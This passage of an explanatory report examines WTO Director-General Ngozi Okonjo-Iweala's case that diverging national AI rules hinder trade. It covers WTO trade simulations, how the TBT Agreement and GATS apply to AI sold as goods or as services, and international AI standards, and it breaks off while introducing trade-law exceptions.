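# Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala on National AI Rules, Trade and the Role of the WTO

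## The WTO, its Director-General and the first AI laws, to November 2024

Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, a Nigerian economist, has been Director-General of the World Trade Organization (WTO) since March 2021. She argues that governments are writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that differ enough from one another to hold back trade, especially for small firms and poorer countries. She thinks the WTO can help through transparency, discussion and its existing trade rules, though she accepts that governing AI involves much more than trade.

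### What the WTO does and who decides

The WTO has 166 members, most of them states, plus a few customs territories such as Hong Kong and the European Union. It opened in 1995 as the successor to a 1947 treaty on trade in goods. Its main function, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), is to keep trade flowing "as smoothly, predictably and freely as possible". Members negotiate binding agreements and monitor one another's trade policies through periodic reviews and in committees where a government can question another's draft law. A member that thinks another has broken an agreement can bring a formal dispute, although the appeal stage stopped working in December 2019.

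Members take decisions by consensus, which formally means that nobody present objects. In CSIS's *A Conversation with WTO Director General Dr. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala* (2026), an interview at the Washington think tank, Okonjo-Iweala said that at the WTO "consensus is practiced as unanimity". She gave the example of a conference of trade ministers in Cameroon in March 2026, where two of the 166 members blocked a compromise on customs duties for electronic transmissions that the other 164 were ready to accept. She values the fact that the smallest country has the same power as the largest, but she also said that it holds the organisation back. Any one member could therefore block a WTO-wide agreement on AI. Some members can still negotiate a plurilateral agreement among themselves, which does not bind the rest.

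The Director-General heads the WTO Secretariat, a staff of roughly 630 people in Geneva. She can commission research, call meetings, work with the heads of other international bodies and nudge ministers towards a deal, but she cannot vote, make a trade rule or order a member to change its law. In one example she described to CSIS, Colombia's vice president asked her to help bring Latin American and Caribbean trade ministers together with African ones, and they met for the first time at the Cameroon conference. "Members did the work", she said, while she and her staff were "kind of behind, trying to make it happen".

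The same limits apply to the Secretariat's publications. Its first full report on AI, *Trading with Intelligence* (2024), opens with a disclaimer that the Secretariat takes sole responsibility for the text, which does not necessarily reflect members' positions and is not an authoritative reading of WTO law. The report's findings are therefore the staff's and, like Okonjo-Iweala's own statements in speeches, do not commit any government.

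### Trade as a means to development

Okonjo-Iweala came to the WTO from development economics rather than trade diplomacy. She wrote her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on rural credit in Nigeria. She spent 25 years at the World Bank, rising to managing director, and was Nigeria's finance minister from 2003 to 2006 and from 2011 to 2015.

That background shows in how she talks about the job. When the CSIS interviewer asked about the "intersection" of trade and development, she rejected the premise, saying that "Trade is a means to an end, not an end in itself." The end is growth and, through growth, development. She did not claim that trade achieves this alone or always does it well. Growth can fail to benefit most citizens, some regions of rich countries have lost jobs without compensation, and Africa still has less than 3 per cent of world trade.

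She also said she had been trying to change what developing countries ask for at the WTO. They tend to look for exemptions and technical assistance in an agreement. She wanted them to ask first whether the agreement will make their economies grow. On this view, a foreign regulation that shuts out a small exporter matters because it reduces growth in the exporter's country, even if the regulation is not protectionist.

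### The two agreements that bear most on AI rules

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers product regulations, standards and testing for goods. Governments may still protect health, safety and other public interests, but they may not use product rules to discriminate against foreign goods or restrict trade more than the purpose requires. Members must also normally send one another a formal notice, called a notification, of a new rule while it is still a draft, so that others can comment before it is final. A safety regulation for self-driving cars would fall under this agreement.

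Services come under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Each member lists the service sectors it opens to foreign suppliers and on what terms, so a government's obligations to its trading partners depend heavily on its own list. GATS applies when a firm in Nairobi sells AI translation over the internet to a customer in Lisbon. The boundary between goods and services can be awkward, since a car is a good but the online service that runs its navigation may well be a service.

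### Fragmentation, interoperability and uniform rules

Regulatory fragmentation means that countries' rules differ, so a seller has to meet separate requirements in each market. A company that sells software for sorting job applications might need an outside audit for bias in one country, registration with a ministry in another, and a particular kind of technical file in a third. Each requirement may be sensible, but the company has to pay to meet all of them, which is harder for a firm of ten people than for one of ten thousand.

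Uniform rules would remove the problem by applying the same requirements everywhere. Interoperability is less demanding because countries can keep different rules, but compliance in one country counts, wholly or partly, in another. For example, if the second country's regulator accepts the first country's bias audit, the company pays for only one audit.

Uniform AI rules are probably out of reach. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI regulation touches privacy, morality and property, on which cultures differ, and that even the European Union and the United States take radically different approaches to privacy and free speech. Regulators can make their rules interoperable without agreeing on those values, but they do need to understand one another's terms. The UK Government's *UK statement at WTO AI conference*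 describes work with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, on a tool that defines the key terms in different AI governance frameworks and maps how they relate. This is only groundwork, because a shared glossary does not oblige any regulator to accept a foreign certificate.

Okonjo-Iweala applied the idea of interoperability to carbon pricing before she applied it to AI. In her *Per Jacobsson Lecture* (2024), which the IMF hosted on 26 October, she described a task force of international organisations that was developing shared carbon metrics and, eventually, a common framework for comparing national carbon-pricing policies. The aim was "interoperability of approaches", not one carbon price for everybody. She also mentioned similar work with the steel industry on standards for low-carbon steel.

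She uses "fragmentation" more loosely. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023, the WTO reported, she urged governments to respond to growing fragmentation with stronger multilateral cooperation. In the lecture she cited a WTO estimate that a split of the world into two trading blocs would reduce global output by about 5 per cent in the longer term. Both remarks concern geopolitics, and the 5 per cent figure does not measure the cost of differing AI laws.

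Carbon policy is again the closer parallel. In 2026 she told CSIS that carbon border charges and taxes had become "a fragmented system of over a hundred of these now, or almost". She blamed this partly on environment and trade ministers never talking to each other. The environment ministers were not "trying to be evil against trade", she said, but were focused on their own area. She was not speaking about AI, but AI laws are also usually written outside trade ministries.

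### The rules in place by late 2024

The number of economies with a national AI strategy rose from three in 2017 (Canada, China and Finland) to 75 in 2023, according to the WTO Secretariat's *Trading with Intelligence*. Around 30 per cent of developing economies had some AI policy measure, but among the least-developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest, only Uganda did.

These numbers are a limited measure of obstacles to trade, because a strategy is often a plan for research money, skills and computing power that places no requirements on foreign sellers. By the Secretariat's breakdown, only about 18 per cent of the national AI initiatives on the OECD's list in March 2024 concerned guidelines and regulations, a category that includes the bodies that oversee them. Most AI-related legislation since 2016 aimed to build a country's AI capacity rather than restrict the use of AI. The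 jump from 3 to 75 shows government interest, but the requirements exporters faced came from a much smaller set of laws, and the largest markets had designed theirs differently from one another.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, was the world's first comprehensive horizontal AI law, meaning one that applies across sectors. It regulates AI systems according to risk, banning a few practices, placing heavy duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and requiring much less of most other systems. It also applies to foreign companies that put AI systems on the EU market, which makes it a trade matter as well as a domestic one.

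The United States had no equivalent. Federal policy rested on a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden, existing laws and a growing number of agency rules. The Secretariat cites Stanford University figures showing 25 AI-related regulatory measures in 2023, up from one in 2016. States added their own laws, such as Colorado's May 2024 law on discrimination by high-risk AI systems. A foreign supplier could therefore face different requirements within the same country.

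China regulated particular uses of AI one at a time. Rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, rules for synthetic media such as deepfakes in January 2023, and rules for generative AI services offered to the public in August 2023. A company whose product both recommends and generates content could be subject to more than one set of rules.

Other governments were still deciding how to regulate AI or had adopted voluntary tools. Brazil's legislators were weighing a prescriptive, European-style bill against a looser one based on principles. Singapore had published a framework for responsible AI in 2019, and in 2022 it launched AI Verify, software that companies can use to test their own AI systems against a set of governance principles.

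In a 2024 study that the Secretariat summarises, Johannes Fritz and colleagues compared eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions, including the EU, the US and China. They found differences at each level they examined. Governments had different priorities, often imposed different requirements to serve the same priority, and worded the same requirement differently or applied it to a different range of systems. The last finding is perhaps the most useful for trade policy, because differences in wording and scope among governments that want the same thing look largely accidental and should be easier to remove than differences over values.

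Laws that are not about AI can have the same effect. Japan changed its copyright law in 2018 so that developers may train AI models on protected works for any purpose, including commercial ones, without asking permission. EU law lets copyright owners opt out of such use, except where research organisations mine texts for science, and the AI Act requires providers of generative models to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. A model trained lawfully in Japan may therefore raise problems in the EU. The Secretariat also counted 96 measures in 40 economies that, as of early 2023, required companies to store or process data locally. More than two-thirds also prohibited the data from leaving.

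The EU's bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose AI models since August 2025, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. In the US, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in December of that year he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The EU's horizontal law is still in place in late 2026. The US approach has become partly a dispute between the federal government and the states.

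### Her record before the 2024 report

Okonjo-Iweala spoke about digital trade well before she spoke about AI rules. At Davos on 17 January 2023 she said the future of trade was services, digital and green, a line she came to repeat often. The World Economic Forum reported the Davos remarks in *WTO Director-General Says Future of Trade Is 'Digital, Green and Inclusive'* (2023).

Okonjo-Iweala discussed AI briefly in the October 2024 lecture. She expected its commercial use to speed up digital trade, and she warned that if the future of trade is digital, "the future of protectionism could be as well", since governments can put up digital barriers even more easily than barriers to physical goods. She proposed basic rules for digital trade. About 90 WTO members were then negotiating some, starting with practical matters such as electronic signatures and consumer protection. They had left the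 harder question of cross-border data flows, which she called "a critical element in AI", for a second phase. She did not mention the EU's AI Act or any other national AI law. Her concern was that governments might put up barriers against digital imports, rather than that well-meant safety rules might be incompatible.

Her position on AI rules specifically starts with *Trading with Intelligence*, which the Secretariat launched on 21 November 2024 at its first conference on AI and trade. The opening remarks that the WTO reported were mostly about opportunity: AI "could lower the barriers to market entry" for small businesses, detect supply chain disruptions and streamline customs procedures. But in her foreword, she wrote of "looming concerns about regulatory fragmentation" and asked what the WTO could do about them.

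## Her case against diverging AI rules, November 2024 to September 2025

In her foreword to the WTO Secretariat's 2024 report, Okonjo-Iweala discussed what AI could do for trade before turning to regulation. She wrote that AI can lower trade costs, raise productivity and give firms new products to export, such as autonomous vehicles. The size of these gains depends on how widely AI spreads, and the world will lose much of them if poorer economies cannot adopt it. She warned of a growing "AI divide", a gap in the ability to build and use AI between rich and poor economies and between large and small firms.

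She also saw a risk in regulation. Governments have to work out how to treat products that contain AI, how to protect privacy and how intellectual property law should apply, and she wanted them to do so "in a globally coordinated manner". The WTO's rules and dispute procedures matter here, she wrote, but its role as a forum is particularly suited to a technology that is complex, changes quickly and inherently crosses borders. She conceded that global AI governance "cannot be reduced to trade issues", but argued that trade policy has an important part in it and that an organisation with members of every size and income level is well placed to join the debate, which could be true even if the WTO never wrote a rule on AI.

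In public, including at the November launch, she talked more about what AI could do for trade than about rules. At Davos in January 2025, according to GZERO Media, she said that world trade could increase by about 14 per cent by 2040, but only if developing countries had the electricity and the capacity to use AI. Without them, she said, the increase would be half as large.

Okonjo-Iweala said more about rules on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which France and India co-hosted. In a post about her panel on AI governance, carried by Voice of Nigeria, she called for global cooperation "along with constant dialogue to avoid regulatory fragmentation". In a television interview the same day, covered in Newsflare's *WTO chief stresses China's key role in global AI governance* (2025), she said that AI governance urgently needed worldwide participation, including China's, if all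 countries were to share the benefits. The Jordan Times reported that she also cited a calculation by her staff at the summit, which was again about adoption, in this case "near universal" use of AI. On rules, she was asking governments to keep talking to one another, which is much less than asking them to pass the same law.

### How separate tests add up

Her foreword does not explain how differing rules reduce trade, but the WTO Secretariat argues in the body of the report that the cost of complying with them can act as a trade barrier for AI businesses.

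An example with invented figures shows how much company size matters. Two companies sell hiring software in five countries, each of which requires a test and a technical file that together cost €50,000. The small company sells €200,000 of software a year in each country, and the large one sells €20 million. Both make a profit of 20 per cent of sales before paying for testing. In the first case, every country requires its own test. In the second, four countries accept the test from the fifth and charge €5,000 each to register it.

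| Invented example, five countries together | Small exporter | Large exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | €1 million | €100 million |
| Profit before testing | €200,000 | €20 million |
| Cost of five separate tests | €250,000 | €250,000 |
| Profit or loss after separate tests | −€50,000 | €19.75 million |
| Cost if countries accept one test | €70,000 | €70,000 |
| Profit if countries accept one test | €130,000 | €19.93 million |

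Separate tests would cost each company €250,000, which is 25 per cent of the small company's sales and 0.25 per cent of the large one's. The small company would lose €10,000 in each country, so it would stay out. Mutual acceptance would save each company €180,000. This makes little difference to the large company but makes exporting worthwhile for the small one. Even under uniform rules, each would still pay €50,000 for one test, so the case against fragmentation applies only to the other €200,000.

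A real company may have to pay for testing more than once, because software updates and new data change AI products after they go on sale, and a certificate can go out of date. Under the EU's AI Act, a change that may affect a high-risk system's compliance can require a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change and included it in the original assessment. If five countries each defined a significant change differently, the company might face five timetables for retesting as well as five tests.

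As evidence that this happens in practice, the Secretariat cites Humera Malik, chief executive of Canvass AI, a start-up that sells AI to industrial firms. She told a WTO workshop that divergent regulations strain a company's resources, are hard to follow without specialist knowledge and affect which markets it enters. Her account matches the example, but it is one company's experience and she gave no cost figure.

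### What the 2024 simulations measure

The numbers Okonjo-Iweala quoted come from the WTO Global Trade Model, a computer model of the world economy that projects trade by region and sector. The WTO Secretariat's economists began with a projection to 2040 without AI. They then assumed that AI would make workers more productive and that it would make trade cheaper by improving logistics, helping firms comply with trade regulations and reducing language barriers.

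They ran four scenarios by combining two assumptions about productivity with two about adoption. The productivity gain was either large, following a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate, or small, following a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Adoption was either even across the world or uneven, with larger gains for regions better prepared for AI.

In the scenario with large productivity gains and even adoption, cumulative growth in world trade to 2040 was almost 14 percentage points higher than without AI. With small gains and uneven adoption, it was just under 7 points higher. The results differed most for low-income economies, which gained 18.1 points of trade growth in the better scenario and 6.5 in the worse one. They varied much less for high-income economies.

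Her remark at Davos that the increase halves without broad adoption is therefore a little too simple. The scenario with half the growth assumes uneven adoption, but it also uses Acemoglu's much lower productivity estimate. Both assumptions lower the extra growth in digitally delivered services, such as online consulting or translation. That growth was 17.8 points in the best scenario and 11 in the worst. It was 13.2 and 15.7 points in the two scenarios that changed only one assumption, so uneven adoption cannot account for the whole fall.

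More importantly for her argument about rules, none of the four scenarios varies how much countries' AI laws differ. The Secretariat says regulatory capacity helps a country prepare for AI, but that is about how well a country can regulate, and two capable regulators can still write incompatible rules. Compliance costs enter the model only as something that AI reduces. Some press coverage obscured this limitation. *WTO warns about global fragmentation in AI regulation*, in the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, reported the WTO as arguing that strong trade growth would depend largely on how governments design their regulations. The Secretariat does warn about fragmentation, but its growth figures do not measure how fragmentation affects trade.

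The Secretariat also notes that its model leaves out the trade that would come from building digital infrastructure, as well as the possibility that AI creates new products or makes old ones disappear. The assumption that medium-skilled workers gain most when adoption is even is based on arguments by economists such as David Autor, and the Secretariat acknowledges that it should ideally be based on quantitative work.

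### The shift to inclusion in 2025

Ten months later, in her foreword to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, Okonjo-Iweala put more weight on who would share in the gains from AI. She wrote that many people and regions had missed out on the benefits of globalisation, and that their exclusion has much to do with today's trade tensions. She did not want AI to repeat this. She still raised the problem of differing rules, but now listed regulatory coherence after closing digital divides and investing in workers. She also announced a Digital Trade and Frontier Technologies Hub within the Secretariat to monitor developments and support members.

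The new simulations reflect this change of emphasis. The Secretariat's economists added a sector for AI services (developing and running AI models) and examined how far poorer economies would catch up. The results below are increases by 2040 over the baseline projection.

| Scenario | What happens | World trade | GDP, low-income economies | GDP, high-income economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology divergence | Poorer economies do not catch up; high-skilled workers gain most | 33.7% | 7.6% | 13.7% |
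| Policy catch-up | Economies with weaker digital infrastructure and related policies close half the gap; medium-skilled workers gain most | 35.5% | 11.0% | 12.2% |
| Technology catch-up | As in policy catch-up, and productivity in tasks done with AI also moves towards the best region's level | 36.7% | 15.3% | 12.4% |
| AI-services catch-up | Economies that are weak at producing AI services become better at it | 35.6% | 11.0% | 12.2% |

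World GDP rises by 12 to 13 per cent across the scenarios. In her foreword, Okonjo-Iweala puts the trade increase at "nearly 40 per cent", rounding up from the highest result of 36.7 per cent.

These trade figures are more than double those of 2024, mainly because the model changed. The WTO Secretariat attributes the difference to additional ways AI lowers trade costs, an AI services sector that trades heavily across borders, and higher productivity growth. Because the estimates changed this much in ten months, they are better treated as illustrations than as forecasts.

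The comparison between scenarios is more useful. World trade grows by roughly a third in all of them, but the GDP gain for low-income economies is twice as large in the third scenario as in the first. Producing AI services at home adds almost nothing, because countries can import them. This is decent support for her concern about the AI divide, and it suggests poor countries should worry more about using AI than about building their own models.

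It does not support her concern about fragmentation, because the 2025 scenarios do not isolate the effect of diverging AI rules either. Even the policy catch-up scenario only raises the digital readiness of economies that lag behind, and a country could improve its broadband and digital policies while still refusing every foreign test certificate.

AI might even reduce the cost of complying with divergent rules. The WTO Secretariat suggests that it could help firms navigate the differing national regulations that hold back trade in professional services. In a 2025 survey of 158 businesses by the WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce, about four in five firms, small and large alike, expected AI to reduce their trade compliance costs. But firms that use AI to understand foreign rules must still undergo the tests those rules require, and small firms were less likely to use AI at all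 (41 per cent, compared with over 60 per cent of large firms). Firms in the survey also named regulatory uncertainty as an obstacle to using AI in trade. That problem is related to divergence but distinct from it, because two countries' rules can be clear and still conflict.

### Estimates for data rules

The closest estimate of the cost of fragmentation concerns data rules. In a 2024 study that the WTO Secretariat cites, OECD and WTO researchers estimated that the world would lose more than 1 per cent of real GDP if rules on cross-border data flows split between geopolitical blocs. If all economies fully restricted their data flows, global GDP would fall by 5 per cent and exports by 10 per cent.

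The second estimate is larger but less relevant, because it measures the effect of every country having the same restrictive rule. Only the 1 per cent figure measures the effect of rules that differ between countries.

The researchers also found that removing all data rules would reduce GDP. Trade would become cheaper, but consumers would trust digital products less and pay less for them. This finding counts against using the study to argue for deregulation. It fits better with Okonjo-Iweala's position, since she asks governments to coordinate their rules, not to give them up.

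A 2023 study by Ruiqi Sun and Daniel Trefler, which the Secretariat summarises, provides some direct evidence that data rules affect trade in AI products. Sun and Trefler found that AI increased the number of foreign users of mobile apps tenfold, but that the effect was half as large where users lived in economies with strong restrictions on data flows. AI developers need data from many places, so laws on data are partly laws on AI. But AI laws also cover matters such as testing, documentation and human oversight, so the cost of diverging AI rules could be smaller or larger than the 1 per cent estimate.

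### When rules differ because values differ

Some AI rules differ because societies want different things. One country may accept facial recognition in railway stations for security, while another may find it intolerable. In that case, a foreign seller's extra costs result from a political choice that the importing country was entitled to make, and calling this "fragmentation" makes the choice sound like a technical fault.

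The WTO Secretariat admits much of this. It wrote that the meaning and relative importance of values such as public morals, human dignity and fairness may vary across societies, so rules about them are prone to fragmentation. It calls risks to these values "immaterial", as distinct from material risks like physical injury. A self-driving car can present both. Engineers can measure whether the car brakes in time, but they have no comparable test for how much its cameras should be allowed to record of people on the pavement. The Secretariat also cites two legal scholars, Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, who seriously doubt that anyone can translate fundamental rights into technical standards with measurable limits.

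It responds by narrowing the complaint to fragmentation that is "unnecessary or avoidable". Fritz and colleagues found differences among governments with the same priority, which partly supports this narrower complaint. Eduardo Paranhos, a Brazilian lawyer who contributed an opinion piece to the 2024 report, suggested that countries could more easily harmonise their laws if they focused on high-risk uses of AI and did not regulate its development.

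The answer is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide which differences are avoidable. A government can claim that a protectionist rule reflects national values, and an exporter can call a rule red tape even when it does reflect those values. Okonjo-Iweala's two forewords don't explain how to tell these cases apart, although the WTO agreements contain some partial tests.

### Whether AI distracts the WTO

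Other critics thought she should be working on other things. Kanth (2024), in *DG touts AI’s benefits for global trade, despite failures on core issues*, written for the advocacy organisation Third World Network, quoted an unnamed African former chair of the General Council, the members' main decision-making body between ministerial conferences. The former chair said the WTO had failed to deliver on its mandated issues under Okonjo-Iweala, and that her preoccupation with climate change and AI, which belong to UN bodies, "only tends to deflect focus from the WTO's core issues". Other people who asked not to be quoted told Kanth that the AI report made "tall" claims at a time when enforcement of the existing rules was weak. Okonjo-Iweala was then seeking a second term, and because the critics were anonymous, it is hard to know how much of their criticism was about AI.

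Her foreword partly answers the article, though it appeared first. She wrote that the WTO matters as a forum as well as for its rules and dispute rulings, and that members themselves were slowly bringing AI onto the agendas of its committees. This answers the point about enforcement fairly well, because governments can discuss a draft AI law whether or not the appeal stage is working. It is less convincing on priorities, because delegates have limited time, especially in small delegations, and she did not say which other business should make way for AI. The suggestion that other bodies already cover AI is weaker, at least for trade, because by 2025 the WTO Secretariat found that most international AI initiatives made little or no reference to trade.

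## What the agreements on technical barriers and services can do, 2024 to 2026

What the WTO can do about a national AI rule depends first on whether the AI is sold as a good or as a service, and the same software can be either. Suppose a company in Malaysia develops an AI tool that looks for fractures and tumours in X-rays. It first sells the tool inside a scanner, which hospitals in another WTO member import. Later it stops selling the scanner and offers the tool as a cloud service, and the hospitals upload their images to a server in Malaysia and get the findings back. A missed tumour is equally dangerous in both cases, but the importing government has many more obligations when it regulates the scanner than when it regulates the cloud service.

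### The scanner

The TBT Agreement applies to the scanner if the importing country's rule is a "technical regulation". Under Annex 1 and the rulings on it, this is a mandatory rule that sets the characteristics of an identifiable product, or the processes and production methods related to those characteristics. A rule that every AI scanner must find 95 per cent of the fractures in a set of reference images would qualify. Articles 5 to 9 contain parallel provisions for testing and certification.

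Article 2.1 requires the country to treat the Malaysian scanner no worse than similar scanners made at home or in any third country, so it could not demand an outside audit only for foreign AI. Article 5.1.1 sets the same rule for testing.

Under Article 2.2, the rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective. The article's open list of objectives includes national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, health, safety and the environment. A government that challenges a rule normally has to point to an alternative that would restrict trade less and work as well. If the importing country requires tests on images of its own patients, it has a decent medical reason, because a tool trained on one population may be less accurate on another. Requiring its own laboratory to repeat every test already done in Malaysia would be harder to defend. Article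 2.2 is probably the closest the WTO comes to a test of which regulatory differences are avoidable. Under Article 2.3, a country also may not keep a rule once circumstances have changed and a less restrictive one would do, which is useful for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

Articles 2.4 and 5.4 require countries to base their rules and tests on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. Article 2.5 gives countries an incentive to comply, because a regulation that pursues a legitimate objective in accordance with such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. For AI, it is difficult to find a standard that is specific enough. ISO, a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, told the TBT Committee in June 2024 about ISO/IEC 42001, which it described as the first standard for AI management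 systems. The standard covers how an organisation manages the risks of AI but does not specify how well a product must perform, such as how many fractures a scanner must find.

Articles 2.9 and 5.6 require the country to notify a draft rule that may significantly affect trade if the draft departs from the relevant standard or no such standard exists. The country must do so while it can still change the draft, and must give other members reasonable time to comment (the Committee recommends at least 60 days). It must take their comments into account but does not have to follow them. The Malaysian company can find the draft through ePing, a free alert service, and ask its own government to object.

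Two further provisions come closest to interoperability. Under Article 2.7, members must give positive consideration to accepting another country's different regulation as equivalent if it fulfils the same objectives. Under Article 6.1, they must accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives the same assurance. Both leave the judgement to the importing country, so a regulator with real doubts about a Malaysian laboratory can refuse its certificate. Governments can settle the matter in advance through a mutual recognition agreement. A 2023 study by Cernat, cited by the WTO Secretariat, found that these agreements tend to increase the value of exports by 15 to 40 per cent, though that figure is not specific to AI.

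If Malaysia still considers the rule excessive, it can raise a specific trade concern in the TBT Committee, which members set up under Article 13 to consult one another. The importing country then has to explain the rule to its trading partners, but the committee doesn't vote or issue a ruling. The Secretariat considers the practice a success. By late 2024, it counted about 56,000 notified measures since 1995, around 830 concerns and only 11 disputes in which adjudicators had ruled on TBT claims.

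This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the 56,000 measures presumably never bothered anyone, and a government may stop raising a concern because it has given up. The Council for Trade in Goods, a separate body that also hears trade concerns, has better figures. According to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026), members had reported 35 per cent of the 241 concerns raised there between 1995 and May 2026 as fully or partly resolved. That is respectable for a procedure without judges, but about two-thirds of the concerns have no reported solution.

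### The cloud service

The TBT Agreement does not cover services, so GATS applies once the company moves to the cloud. Some GATS duties apply to nearly all services. Under Article II, a country may not treat Malaysian suppliers worse than suppliers from another foreign country, and under Article III, it must publish its rules.

The duties that would open the market bind a country only to the extent set out in its schedule, which is its own list of sectors. Article XVI, on market access, rules out quotas and similar limits, and Article XVII, on national treatment, rules out favouring domestic suppliers. In a dispute over American restrictions on internet gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body decided in 2005 that a ban on remote supply amounts to a quota of zero. A country that has fully opened the relevant sector to cross-border supply therefore cannot ban diagnosis by foreign servers unless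 an exception applies, though a country that has not listed the sector can.

According to the Secretariat's 2024 report, 84 of 141 schedules (the EU counts as one) contained commitments on computer services, and 53 covered the whole sector. About two-thirds of the commitments on individual computer services placed no sector-specific limit on cross-border supply. These commitments could help the Malaysian company, but the importing country could argue that looking for tumours is a medical service, even if a computer does it. On average, members have made commitments in only about a third of all service subsectors. Marta Soprana, in a thesis on AI and GATS, found that AI's peculiar features create some uncertainty about how rules negotiated in the early 1990s apply to it.

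GATS also has rules on domestic regulation in Article VI, which requires countries to administer their measures reasonably, objectively and impartially in the sectors they have listed. More detailed disciplines on licensing, qualifications and technical standards entered into force in February 2024, and 72 governments, which account for 92.5 per cent of world services trade, have committed to them. These disciplines provide for governments to publish draft rules in advance and let interested people comment, which serves part of the purpose of a TBT notification. GATS is weaker on recognition. Article VII allows a country to recognise foreign licences and certificates but does not oblige it to. If it recognises those of one country, it must give others a chance to show that theirs deserve the same.

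The company therefore loses the protection of the TBT duties on international standards, draft notifications and foreign test results when it moves its software from the scanner to a server. Kholofelo Kugler, a trade law scholar who answered a survey for the Secretariat's report, warned that governments might not notify the WTO of rules that apply only to AI-enabled services. Kugler suggested that they also notify the WTO's services council of draft rules. This modest change would help with a difference between the two agreements that seems accidental, since their negotiators did not have software like this in mind.

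In practice, the boundary is less strict. Members have argued for decades, without settling the question, about whether software delivered electronically is a good or a service. A law such as the EU's AI Act applies to both the scanner and the cloud service, and the EU notified the whole draft under the TBT Agreement. Other governments can do the same. The TBT Committee also discussed "intangible digital products", including AI, at a session in June 2023. One difficulty raised there, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*, was that the properties of these products change as they evolve.

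### What governments have done with AI rules

The EU notified its draft AI Act on 11 November 2021, about seven months after the European Commission had proposed it. China raised a concern in March 2022, and the Committee discussed it until June 2023. China considered the definition of an AI system too broad and asked the EU to remove regulators' access to source code. It later questioned the certification procedures and the penalties. The EU replied that its definition was technology-neutral and took account of the OECD's. It said regulators would see source code only after a reasoned request, where they needed it to check a high-risk system.

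The final law moved slightly closer to what China wanted. Its definition is now closer to the OECD's, and regulators may demand source code only if documents and other tests have proved insufficient. But European governments and businesses had also wanted a narrower definition, so it is impossible to say how much China's objections contributed.

Members have rarely notified rules specifically about AI. Kenya became the first developing member to do so in April 2024, with a code of practice on AI applications. Notifications about related technologies are more common. By late 2024 the Secretariat had counted 71 on connected devices, autonomous vehicles, robotics and industrial automation, and five trade concerns about such rules. The Committee may well see AI more often in regulations on cars or machines than in rules specifically about AI, which is consistent with the agreement's focus on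 goods.

On 11 November 2025 the Committee held a session on international standards for AI, semiconductors and GPS. Speakers said that standards had to keep pace with innovation and that developing countries needed help to take part in writing them, according to the WTO's *Los Miembros examinan normas sobre tecnología, abordan 70 preocupaciones comerciales*. Members discussed 70 trade concerns that week, 12 of them new. The Secretariat's summary of the new ones mentions subjects from cybersecurity to cosmetics but not AI. Members also adopted guidance on reporting later changes to a draft. This could matter for AI laws. The EU, for example, added its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, after notifying its original draft.

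A year later, AI was no longer among the main topics at the Committee's 100th meeting, held from 10 to 13 November 2026. Members discussed industrial 3D printing, interoperable data standards and 79 trade concerns, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). They also adopted guidelines for sharing information voluntarily through notifications, which might encourage governments to notify AI rules that fall outside the agreement. Okonjo-Iweala told the meeting that much of the WTO's value to members comes from "quiet, regular, nuts-and-bolts work". The Committee is a good example of this, but so far it has done rather little of it on AI rules.

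Nobody had tested an AI rule in a formal dispute by November 2024, according to the Secretariat.

### Standards from outside the WTO

Article 2.4 gives legal weight to standards that the WTO does not write. Deputy Director-General Jean-Marie Paugam stated at the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul in December 2025 that the WTO does not set standards. The summit's main document, the Seoul Statement on AI, came from three standard-setting bodies: ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. ISO expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries (*International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025).

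WTO members have some influence over how these bodies work. In 2000 the TBT Committee agreed on six principles for developing international standards, including transparency, openness and consensus, and many standards bodies follow them. The TBT Agreement also encourages every member to participate fully in developing standards. But that takes engineers with time and travel budgets, and the Secretariat acknowledges that developing economies often lack the resources and expertise to follow several complex standards at once. A small country can therefore have an equal say at the WTO but no representative among the experts who write an AI standard that its exporters will later have to meet.

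Standards also deal with accuracy better than with human rights. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* argues that some AI standards leave human rights to each country's "applicable legal requirements", or replace them with vaguer terms such as "ethics" and "trust". Companies may then be able to use the same standard in many countries, but it does not protect people equally in each. This flexibility is part of what makes the standard useful to exporters, so the interests of trade and human rights conflict here.

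Some scholars whom the Secretariat cites think the difficulty is manageable. Countries could start with shared definitions, or with general principles such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and leave the details open. For the X-ray tool, each country would still decide whether a patient may insist on a human radiologist.

Rules about rights also fit the TBT Agreement poorly. The AI Act's requirements on risk management and human oversight concern how companies develop and use a system at least as much as what the system is. It is unclear whether they are related closely enough to product characteristics for the agreement to cover them. In 2024, a panel in a palm oil dispute between Malaysia and the EU accepted that being "renewable" could be a characteristic of a biofuel, which suggests a broad reading. By analogy, being "high-risk" might be a characteristic of an AI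 scanner, but no panel has had to decide that.

### Exceptions and blocked appeals

A rule that conflicts with a country's commitments can still be lawful. GATS Article XIV permits measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, health or privacy, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protectionism. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on goods, has similar exceptions.

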